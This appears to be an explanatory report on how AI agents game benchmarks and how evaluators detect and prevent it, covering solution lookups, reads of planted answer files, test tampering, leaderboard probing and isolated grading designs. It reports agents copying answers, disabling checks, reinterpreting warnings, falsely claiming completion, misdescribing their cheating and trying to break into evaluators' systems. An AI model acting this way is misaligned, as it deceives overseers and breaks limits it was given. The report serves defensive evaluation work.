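| Benchmark | What the agents did | Successful cases found | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
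| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | Several models | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman present the percentages as lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. The percentages also combine all the models, most of which never successfully looked up a solution. GPT-5's rate on Cybench was higher than 0.3%, and could have been as high as 7.5% if it attempted each task only once.

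The walkthroughs exist because Cybench reuses challenges from past competitions, whose participants often explain their solutions online. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the flag format and submitted what it found. SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, because its tasks are real software bugs that someone has since fixed. CAISI had given agents internet access so that they could install the software they needed. o3 used it to get a newer version of the code, from GitHub, a code-sharing site, or through a package manager, a program that installs software.

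The fix may also be on the agent's computer. Programmers usually record every change to a project with a tool called git, and a benchmark's copy of the project can include changes made after the bug report. CAISI found that Opus 4 had looked at some of these later changes, including one to tests related to the bug it was fixing. CAISI found no run in which a model had viewed the fix itself.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the harness restores the tests before grading. The low rates in the table are therefore partly due to existing protections.

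### Much higher rates with newer models

The models in CAISI's logs date from 2025 or earlier. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 runs of the newer Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real bugs. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and develops its own model, Composer 2.5. A reviewing model that was not told whether a run had passed classified 57% of the runs as copying the fix from the public web and 9% as taking it from the version history. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

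Jain then removed the history, restricted internet access and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

These figures imply that Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the bugs whose fixes it looked up. Retrieved fixes account for 63% of its 87.1% score, or about 55 percentage points, yet the score fell by only 14.1 points in the second run. If it still solved the bugs it had first solved unaided, it must also have solved about three quarters of those it had looked up. The number of lookups therefore overstates how much a score is inflated, and an evaluator needs the second run to measure the inflation.

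CAISI's 0.1% and Jain's 63% differ partly because they counted different things. CAISI counted cases in all logs on a different benchmark, while Jain counted cases only among successful runs of one recent model. Jain also used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later changes from the version history. Jain found that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

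Cursor has a commercial interest in the comparison, which Jain uses to argue for private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and a company is unlikely to invent such a result about its own product. Poolside, which also develops coding models, had a similar experience. Its *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company's agent found reference solutions in version histories and how, after the company removed these, other shortcuts remained.

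In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The computer had a later version installed, in which the bug didn't occur, so the agent inferred that someone had fixed it and searched for the fix. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, that recognized the test after processing about 30 million tokens and searched for its specification.

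### Limiting access and stating the rules

Jain's harness removes the version history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring. It also blocks network access, except to sites that distribute software packages. This exception may still let an agent download the fix, because in CAISI's logs o3 got newer code through a package manager. A benchmark's author could prevent this by offering only package versions from before the fix.

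CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline. In its cybersecurity evaluations, agents may install packages and visit approved sites. These restrictions can also block legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading a program's documentation or looking up the factors of a large number. An offline score may therefore underestimate what an agent can do at work, where it would have a browser.

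CAISI also found faults in its own instructions. It had never told agents in its Cybench prompt not to look up flags or walkthroughs, so GPT-5 and o3 broke no stated rule. Its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict. In this benchmark, an agent must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, and CAISI had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about it. CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. It rewrote the prompt to allow this but still forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability or finished attack code. It also added a warning that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure.

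Unenforced rules can make comparisons between models less fair, because a model that ignores them gets an advantage over one that follows them. CAISI therefore recommends discarding the runs that break the rules if only a few do. If many do, it suggests adding a check to the scoring so that those runs fail automatically.

CAISI also asks benchmark developers to document what access agents should have. It had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline. Publishing transcripts helps outsiders find such differences. Official solutions help reviewers, but publishing them also makes them available to agents, so CAISI suggests sharing them only on request. CAISI has since contributed to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute on how to build and validate review tools, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

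### What the agent did and what its developer supplied

A leaderboard score is usually for a language model combined with an agent program, whose developer can add instructions and files. In 2026, researchers who audited the logs behind public leaderboards found that in one submission to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agent read the tests directory in 415 of 429 traces (97%). They also found that in another submission, the instruction files that came with the agent contained answers.

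The count in the first case doesn't show why the agent read the tests. Terminal-Bench tasks use Harbor's layout, which normally adds the tests only for grading, so an agent should find none while it works. A change in the setup seems a more likely explanation than 415 separate decisions by the agent to search for answers, but a reviewer would need to see the configuration to be sure.

In the second case, the agent received the answers with its instructions, so it didn't have to search for them. Much the same happened in the datasheet benchmark, but there the answers came from the benchmark, while here they came with the developer's submission. A reviewer has to read everything the developer supplies, including files that the transcript may not show in full. Answers in those files don't prove that the developer intended to cheat, because the developer might have generated the files automatically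 from earlier runs.

In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separate an agent's conduct from weaknesses in the grading. At the data company Scale AI, they asked an agent to write two financial risk reports. The agent opened the file with the expected answer and copied its text word for word, and its reports passed. Shi and colleagues call this an "oracle read" and count it as cheating because the transcript shows the agent opening the file.

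In another task from Shi and colleagues, the agent had to turn untidy data into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. Most of the score depended on matching reference values, so an agent could have scored well by copying them without doing any analysis. That is a fault in the grading even if no agent exploits it, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating it as proof that an agent cheated. They changed the grading to recompute the results from the agent's submission.

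Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable alternative to reading the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute used a language model to review its cybersecurity evaluations and found that every model tried to cheat in some runs (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the researchers asked the models about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

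UK AISI also has people review the transcripts behind its published results, and it knows of no successful cheating in them. In one unsuccessful attempt, an agent given a misconfigured, unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 700 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

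### Canaries

A *canary* is a random value that a benchmark's author hides where an honest solver has no reason to look. If the value turns up in an agent's work, the agent has read something it shouldn't have, and the evaluator can't trust its score. Researchers already put canaries in datasets to find out whether a model was trained on them. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose putting canaries in everything an agent might read during a run.

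For the shop's table, the author could leave a decoy copy of the expected answer in a forbidden folder, with an added row for `q7vx3f9k`, a customer who doesn't appear in the orders. If that name appears in the agent's table, the agent almost certainly copied the decoy, because there are about 2.8 trillion (36⁸) possible names of eight lowercase letters and digits.

An agent that copied only the rows for A and B would leave the canary out of its table, though the canary might still appear in the transcript if the agent printed the whole file. The author also needs a new random name for each run, since an agent could learn a fixed name from published transcripts and leave it out. A canary in one folder cannot detect the use of answers found elsewhere.

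### Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench

A program that monitors the forbidden files can detect when an agent reads them, even if the agent copies nothing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) used this method to measure how often agents look at answers they can access.

Roth and colleagues added a folder called `admin` to each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and put the task's reference solution and tests in it. A separate program records every attempt to read or change these files, and the oracle checks the record after the agent has finished, so the verdict on cheating doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment. They ran five models on every task under five conditions, one without a warning and four with increasingly specific warnings. The 2,225 runs cost about $2,500.

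The table shows the share of completed runs in which an agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Avoid solution and test files | Don't read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
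| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Across all five models, agents accessed the files in 36% of runs when the prompt contained no warning and in 4% when it named the forbidden folder. Of the 18 runs that broke this explicit rule, 14 were by Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other four by GLM-5.2.

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a benchmark's author who knew about a leak would remove it. An author who doesn't know can only ask agents in general terms to avoid unintended solutions. With that request, agents still accessed the files in 26% of runs. Gemini accessed them 12 points more often with the request than without any warning, but with about 87 runs in each group, the difference could be due to chance (95% interval from about −3 to 27).

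The runs without a warning don't measure whether agents disobey. Roth and colleagues write that a file in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the file contains only a note that the folder holds reference solutions and tests used to check the benchmark. An agent could reasonably infer that these weren't meant for it, but nothing forbade it to read them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, which contained the full reference solution. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

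Other agents reinterpreted the warnings. After receiving the general warning, Gemini concluded that applying the planted solution was a valid way to solve the task. GLM-5.2 was told in the prompt not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the solution and test scripts and then considered whether running a file counts as reading it. A ban on any use of the folder would have left less room for that argument.

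Roth and colleagues call their method sound but not complete, using the terms that Barr and colleagues apply to oracles. Every recorded access really happened, but the program misses any shortcut that doesn't involve the planted files. An access is also weaker evidence than a copied answer, because an agent that searches all its files for a word might open the tests without meaning to. Gemini described one of its accesses as accidental. In the runs with the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, when agents are probably still looking around.

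A model's rate on this benchmark is a poor predictor of how often it cheats in other ways. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task, so a model can pass only by ignoring the task. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of these tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, none of them cheated in more than 2% of runs.

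Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish *inner protections*, which rely on how the agent behaves, from *outer protections*, which limit what it can do. The warnings are inner protections, and even the most explicit one didn't stop every model. Keeping both the solution and the tests out of the container while the agent worked would have reduced every rate in the table to zero.

### Hiding the prompts from the developer

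Answers can also leak before a run begins. An outside evaluator who tests a company's model normally has to send the prompts to the company's computers, and the company could use those prompts to improve the model before the next test. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce this risk, but the evaluator can't easily check that the company honors them. If the company instead sent its model to the evaluator, it would risk losing control of a valuable product.

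*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published in August, announced that Google DeepMind had tested a way around this dilemma. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and Google never sees the evaluator's prompts. The model processes the prompts inside a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer whose contents are cryptographically protected even from the computer's operator.

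According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the enclave ran on Google's own cloud service, and the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, written to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that let both sides submit and approve code without revealing their data. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried the same software in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

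If the enclave works as intended, Google can't train a model on these prompts, and the evaluators can reuse them for the next model. The enclave doesn't help with prompts that were already public or with answers that a model memorized from other sources.

The enclave also doesn't control what an agent can do during a run. The pilot tested how a model responds to prompts, but an agent would also have tools. The harness would have to load both the agent's files and the expected answers into the enclave. The encryption that keeps Google out wouldn't stop the agent from opening a readable answer file next to its own. If the enclave allowed internet access, the agent could also look up published solutions. The evaluator would still need to give the agent and the oracle separate permissions and restrict network access.

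Secrecy also makes some errors harder to find. OpenMined reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor its model's responses. If the oracle rejected a correct response, Google would have no transcript to use in challenging the verdict, so the evaluator would have to find such false failures.

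## Leaderboards: how repeated verdicts reveal a hidden answer

An agent allowed to submit more than once can also work out a hidden answer from the verdicts, as the guesses at the shop's table showed. Organizers of machine-learning competitions faced this problem before anyone graded language-model agents.

Kaggle, a website that has hosted such competitions since 2010, gives participants a set of examples with the right answers, called *labels*, and a second set without them. Participants submit predicted labels for the second set, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score so far. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that a participant can climb such a leaderboard without looking at the data.

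### Scoring well with random guesses

Suppose a test has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a participant guesses each one by tossing a coin. About 500 guesses will be right, give or take 16. If the leaderboard shows 512 right, the list of guesses predicts each label slightly better than chance. If it shows 488, the participant can reverse every guess to get a list with 512 right.

The participant submits k such lists, reverses those that score below half, and then takes a majority vote on each label. We can work out the expected accuracy in three steps:

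1. The share of right guesses in a random list has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π) standard deviations. After the reversals, the average list therefore gets a share of 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) right, which is 51.26% for 1,000 labels.
2. On any one label, the number of right votes among k lists averages k/2 + k/√(2πn), with a standard deviation of about √k/2.
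3. The majority is right if more than k/2 votes are right. The average lies above k/2 by k/√(2πn) ÷ √k/2 = √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations.

The expected accuracy is therefore about

Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Random lists submitted (k) | Expected accuracy on 1,000 hidden labels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 4,000 | 94% |

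The participant has learned nothing about the task. On fresh labels, the same procedure would do no better than a coin.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, so only about half the lists vote. By the same calculation, it would reach 71% with 1,000 lists. They simulated it with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted toward the public leaderboard. The leaderboard score kept improving with more submissions, but accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

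Rounding the scores a little doesn't stop the method. Blum and Hardt proved that it still works if every reported score is off by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which changed the scores by far less than that.

An honest analyst can end up in the same position. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training examples and a *holdout set* of another 10,000, set aside to check results. Each example had 10,000 attributes. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into one predictor, which is a common way to work. The data was random, so no predictor could truly beat 50%. But this one scored over 63% on the holdout set, because the analyst had already used that set to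 choose the attributes.

### The same leak in a data pipeline

A pipeline's author usually has a few uncertain choices rather than thousands of labels. Suppose a table has five columns, and each column's description allows eight plausible definitions. For instance, "monthly sales" might or might not include tax, shipping and later refunds, which already makes eight. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible tables, and one of them is correct. The number of submissions an agent needs depends on what the oracle reports:

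| Oracle's report | Submissions needed at most |
|---|---|
| Which columns are correct | 8 |
| How many columns are correct | 36 |
| Whether the whole table is correct | 32,768 |

If the oracle reports whether each column is correct, the agent can test all five at once, as it could with the shop's rows. If it reports only the number of correct columns, the agent can start with any table and change one column at a time, which takes one submission plus seven for each of the five columns. An oracle like ELT-Bench's already compares the columns one by one, so an operator might easily pass on the result for each column to help with debugging.

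An agent faces all 32,768 combinations only if it has no idea which definitions are likely. If it can narrow each column down to two definitions, only 32 combinations remain. More capable agents can rule out more definitions, so the coarse verdict gives less protection against them.

A one-bit verdict can also reveal more in some tests than in others. The first failed table rules out one of 32,768 possibilities. In the label example, a report of "above half" or "below half" rules out about half of all possible answers, and the participant needs no other information to reach 79%.

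Unlike labels recovered from a leaderboard, which are useless on new data, a column definition found by trial and error stays correct when new orders arrive, so the finished pipeline may work perfectly well. But its score no longer shows that the agent could have worked out the definitions from the task, and a company that gives the agent a new table to build won't have an oracle to correct it.

### Query limits and the Ladder

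The simplest remedy is to limit the number of submissions, as CrackMeBench and ArrivalBench do. By the formula above, a limit of 24 keeps the expected accuracy from random guessing at about 55% on 1,000 labels. With ten times as many labels, the limit could be ten times higher for the same expected accuracy. The limit has to cover every run that can share information. If an operator restarts an agent ten times and its notes survive, a limit of 24 per run gives the agent 240 submissions in total.

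A strict limit heavily penalizes agents that make trivial mistakes. An author can reduce this problem by providing a separate public checker for column names and file formats. The checker needs no hidden data, so it can't leak any.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, lets participants submit as often as they like but reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. For accuracy scores, the rule might look like this:

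```python
def ladder(score, best, step):
    if score > best + step:
        best = round(score / step) * step
    return best      # the participant sees only this
```

With a step of 0.02 and a previous best of 0.70, submissions that score 0.55 and 0.715 both get the reply 0.70. A submission that scores 0.733 gets 0.74, the nearest multiple of 0.02.

Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's error as the gap between the score it shows and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. On an ordinary leaderboard, this error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). With the Ladder and a suitable step, it stays within a constant times

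(log k / n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.26. The second grows slowly because the displayed score can rise only about 1/step times, so there are relatively few sequences of replies a participant could see, which limits what they can learn. Blum and Hardt also proved that any rule's error is sometimes at least of the order of √(log k / n), so no rule can do much better.

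The guarantee is weak for small tests, though. With 1,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the theorem limits the error to about 36 percentage points, even with the best choice of step. In the paper's simulated attack, a version of the Ladder that sets its own step had a much smaller error. Only about seven of 1,000 random lists will set a new record, so the participant has about seven useful lists to combine.

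They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's method, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But Kaggle's leaderboard had shown little overfitting in that competition, so the replay is better evidence that the Ladder doesn't harm honest participants than that it protects against dishonest ones.

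The Ladder's main drawback is that it hides small improvements, including real ones, so someone who is debugging can't tell a slightly better submission from a much worse one. It is also weaker against a participant with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed to keep the error at a given level grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of an agent that run in parallel and share notes would presumably have the same effect.

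*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the Ladder's rule, which improved the guaranteed error for n labels from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). Ignoring constants, this lowers the guaranteed error for 1,000 labels from 0.10 to 0.06. The paper also explains why the Ladder tracks only the best submission. Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient method can keep accurate scores for more than about n² submissions if each may depend on the earlier replies.

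### Adding noise

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* adds noise to what the analyst sees. In their algorithm, called Thresholdout, the analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a predictor's accuracy, and the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set:

- If the two values are close, it returns the training value. The analyst, who could already compute this value, learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
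- If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself slightly random, it returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of queries Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63%. The accuracy it reported could still be off by up to 4 percentage points, because it treated any smaller difference as agreement. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings than their proof requires, so the experiment supports the method in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply to it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that returns only yes or no.

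Noise works well for an average over thousands of examples, where a small error does little harm, but less well for a single table, which is either right or wrong. An oracle that sometimes reversed its verdict would produce false passes and false failures. If it drew new noise each time, an agent could also submit the same table repeatedly and trust the most common verdict.

### A final set used once

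Kaggle decides its winners on labels that never counted toward the public leaderboard. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends this for all final evaluations. The random-guess method then gains nothing, however many submissions it used. However, the organizer can't use the examples kept for the final score to give feedback earlier. Those examples also lose their value if people use the published result to choose what to try next.

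In stock-picking research, later market data serves as such a set. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) lets agents refine their strategies on one period and scores them on another that they have not seen. Each model's candidate strategies performed about equally well in the first period and diverged only in the second, so the visible scores couldn't show which strategy to choose.

Testing a pipeline on fresh rows would not reveal that the agent had found the column definitions by trial and error. The final set needs new columns or new tasks to measure whether the agent can interpret descriptions.

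### Agents that work against a hidden score

Two experiments from 2026 tested what language models do with repeated scores, and at first sight the results conflict.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three models speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Each round, the harness tested the new program on a few visible configurations, such as particular problem sizes, and reported its speed and any errors. It kept the program only if the score improved. After the last round, it ran the final program once on a hidden configuration. Gallego never prompted the models to game the test.

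In 53 cases, the final program was at least 5% faster on the visible configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the hidden one. Opus 4.7 made one program about eight times as fast by writing a special branch for a setting that all the visible configurations shared, but on the hidden configuration the program was 10% slower than the original. One of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs was 36.5 times as fast in the visible tests but gave wrong results in the hidden one. Two of the 16 cases were harmless, because the hidden configuration left no room for improvement.

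Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the hidden configuration, and some models wrote a branch for it too, so their programs passed the final check. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the runs, all four of these branches disappeared. On one task, GPT-5.5's program fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original speed on the hidden configuration. A final test is therefore useful only while its inputs are secret and hard to guess.

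In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found much less overfitting. Their agents, based on Claude Opus, trained machine-learning models for eight datasets and sent them to a scorer whose validation data they couldn't see. Depending on the condition, the scorer returned either a numerical score or, using a stricter form of the Ladder, a single bit for whether the model had beaten the previous best. The agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well as those with full scores.

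The one-bit rule also gives a tighter guarantee. With at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million possible histories lead to the seventh improvement. That is few enough for 5,000 validation examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the model's true accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its measured accuracy.

The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. To detect overfitting, the researchers had a language model summarize the agent's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the strategy from the summary and the training data. Honest gains mostly remained in the reproduction, while overfitted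 gains disappeared. The test caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones.

The size of the hidden test probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Gallego's models were graded on a handful of configurations that their code could recognize at run time, while Bertran and colleagues' agents were graded on thousands of examples they couldn't see. Many pipeline benchmarks are closer to Gallego's experiment, because they have one fixed set of inputs that the agent can read and a short list of checks. Their designers shouldn't rely on Bertran and colleagues' reassuring result.

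### LoopSkill: one offline verdict

If the agent never receives a verdict, it can't learn from one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, used such a protocol to test their own product, a control system that requires coding agents to document each step before they may continue. They compared it with an ordinary coding agent and with an agent plus a reviewer on 20 real software bugs, for 60 runs in total. Each run had 30 minutes. A separate process, which the tested systems couldn't influence, handled the grading:

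1. When time was up, the agent lost permission to write. The process recorded every change it had made to the code, or an explicitly empty result if there was none.
2. It froze this record, so that nobody could alter it before grading.
3. The oracle ran once, without a network connection. It restored the official test files, added the private tests and ran a list of tests fixed in advance.
4. It returned a 0 or a 1 only if it could match every test and all of them had run. If the equipment had failed, the result was *null*, which counts as neither a pass nor a failure.
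5. Nobody could rerun a finished case, and no verdict went back to an agent.

The ban on reruns matters because repeating only the failures inflates scores. If an agent solves a task half the time, rerunning each failure once raises its pass rate to 75%. The null category keeps a broken test machine from counting as the agent's mistake. But with only a single run, one unreliable test can produce a wrong verdict that nobody corrects.

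The oracle scored 58 of the 60 runs. The ordinary agent solved 14 of 20 tasks, the agent with a reviewer 11 of 19, and LoopSkill 7 of 19. None of LoopSkill's 19 scored runs completed the system's own closing procedure. Seven could still pass because the oracle scored only the code, not the system's reports about it. The result is easier to believe because it is unfavorable to the researchers' own product.

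The two null results came from leakage rather than ordinary equipment failure. In one, the agent had been exposed to an earlier solution through the coding platform's memory feature, and in the other to private material. Excluding those runs was reasonable, but the memory feature was on in every condition and all three systems worked on the same 20 tasks, so earlier runs may have influenced later ones, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. An operator can prevent this by switching off the memory or clearing it between runs.

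Zhao and colleagues report that LoopSkill's pass rate would be 25 percentage points below that of the agent with a reviewer if both missing verdicts had gone against LoopSkill, and 15 points below if both had gone in its favor. Other benchmarks could easily report the same kind of range for their missing verdicts.

One author had already seen interim results before cutting the experiment from the planned 140 runs to 60. The 20 remaining tasks were a subset chosen before any results existed, which limits the damage, but Zhao and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory. An operator who wants a firm result should keep the scores sealed until the last run ends.

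### Training needs verdicts

A protocol like this suits a final measurement, but an agent can't improve if it never learns whether its work is correct. This is most obvious in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training uses thousands of verdicts, in the form of scores, to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model while a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the coding model's agent program. The main run had 150 steps with about 48 attempts each, for a total of about 7,200 attempts on 400 training tasks. Most of the reward came from the share of hidden tests that passed, which is much more detailed than a pass or fail.

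A model that is allowed to rewrite the agent program could also add the hidden tests to the agent's prompt. The original program doesn't allow this, and an automatic check rejects new versions in which it detects an attempt to restore access to the tests. Chen and colleagues audited the code of the five new versions accepted in the main run and found no access to hidden tests. They also audited a separate search, in which the check rejected all six proposed versions because they tried to restore access.

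Those six rejections show that the risk is real, but not how many attempts the check would miss. Chen and colleagues also point out that inspecting the code doesn't rule out other channels, and that the reward still reaches the model during training. The audit covers access to the tests, so it doesn't measure how much the model learned about them from its scores.

An earlier pilot trained an agent with a weak grader, whose reward combined tests with a language model's judgment. Within ten training steps, the share of attempts in which the agent falsely claimed to have finished rose from 31% to 78%.

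A developer can allow detailed feedback during training if the final tasks are separate. CoHARL's training tasks date from before 2026 and its 110 test tasks from after March 2026. The trained system solved 27.6% of the test tasks, compared with 17.3% for the original model and agent program. It also improved from 44.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a different set of tasks, so it evidently learned more than the answers to its training tests.

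The separation still failed in one archived run, where the 32 tasks that Chen and colleagues used to monitor progress were also among the 110 evaluation tasks. They treat those scores as development results and don't use them in the published comparison. For the main experiment, they took the model from the last training step instead of the one with the best score, which removes one opportunity to fit the test. They warn that repeated validation can lead a developer to choose an agent program that suits the validation tasks too closely, even if neither model ever has access to a test.

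## SplitBench: keeping the answers away from the agent's code

LoopSkill's oracle returned no verdicts to the agents, but it had to run their code, as most graders of programming tasks do. If the tests run in the same environment as that code, the code can alter them, read the answers they contain, or print a false report that every test passed.

The shop's oracle takes the same risk if it reruns the pipeline on new refunds to catch typed-in rows.

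Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench to run that code without trusting it. The framework runs the tests in one place and judges the results in another, so the expected answers never enter an environment that the agent's code could control. They sort the known attacks on graders into six classes:

- *Disclosure of evaluation information:* the agent obtains expected answers or hidden tests and reproduces the right outputs without solving the task.
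- *Forged observations:* the agent's code reports success, and the grader accepts the report without checking it.
- *Tampering with acceptance checks:* the agent changes the tests, the scoring code or a tool they depend on.
- *Cross-case interference:* one test leaves behind files or processes that change the result of another.
- *Malicious evidence:* the agent's code returns output that crashes or misleads the program that reads it.
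- *Access-policy misuse:* the agent visits sites the task doesn't require, or uses a permitted service for something the task doesn't need.

Existing frameworks prevent some of these attacks. The SWE-bench harness applies the agent's changes in a fresh container but reads the verdict from a test log that the agent's code can write to. Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, keeps its scoring code outside the sandbox. But a scorer that has to run the agent's program typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked.

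### From changed files to a verdict

Houlamy and colleagues explain the design with a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The agent has to extend the interpreter that runs code written in ABS, a small scripting language, so that an expression can pick out characters at regular intervals. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` must give `"ace"`. In the original benchmark, one test file contains both the expression and the answer, and this file runs together with the agent's code.

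SplitBench separates them as follows:

1. *Capture.* After the agent has stopped, the harness compares the interpreter's source folder with the original and records the changed files. It leaves out test files and compiled programs.
2. *Replay.* The harness copies the changed files onto a clean image of the task's original environment and builds the interpreter there.
3. *Release of inputs.* The oracle, which runs outside this environment, sends in `"abcdef"[::2]` without the answer.
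4. *Return of raw values.* A small program called an *adapter* passes the expression to the interpreter and returns whatever comes out, such as the text `ace` or an error message. The adapter contains no expected answers.
5. *Comparison.* The oracle checks the returned value against `"ace"`.

The capture step blocks a known attack on Terminal-Bench, in which the agent replaces a download tool that the test setup later uses. The agent's version lies outside the captured folder, so it never reaches the grading environment. A malicious file could also compromise the program that captures the files, so that program has no network connection and executes nothing from the agent's folder. The harness also checks the list of files the program returns.

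Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent's code can take over the adapter as well. Falsely reporting that all tests passed doesn't help, because the oracle requires values. To pass, the code must return `ace` for an expression it first receives during grading, and the correct values for many others. For a well-tested task, that means implementing the feature. The code can't pass the expressions to a later run, because the grading environment has no network and the harness deletes the environment after grading.

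For the shop, the adapter could load new orders and refunds, run the agent's pipeline and return the table it produces. A pipeline with hard-coded rows would fail. The correct table would stay with the oracle.

Some tasks require only an answer in a file, such as the best move in a chess position. The oracle then reads the captured file and runs none of the agent's code.

### The plan and judge functions

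For each task, the benchmark's author writes an oracle with two functions. `plan` splits the hidden data into inputs for the agent's code and expected values that stay with the oracle. `judge` compares the returned values with the expected ones. A simplified illustration:

```python
def plan(hidden_data, seed):
    cases = []
    for test in hidden_data:
        inputs = [item["input"] for item in test]
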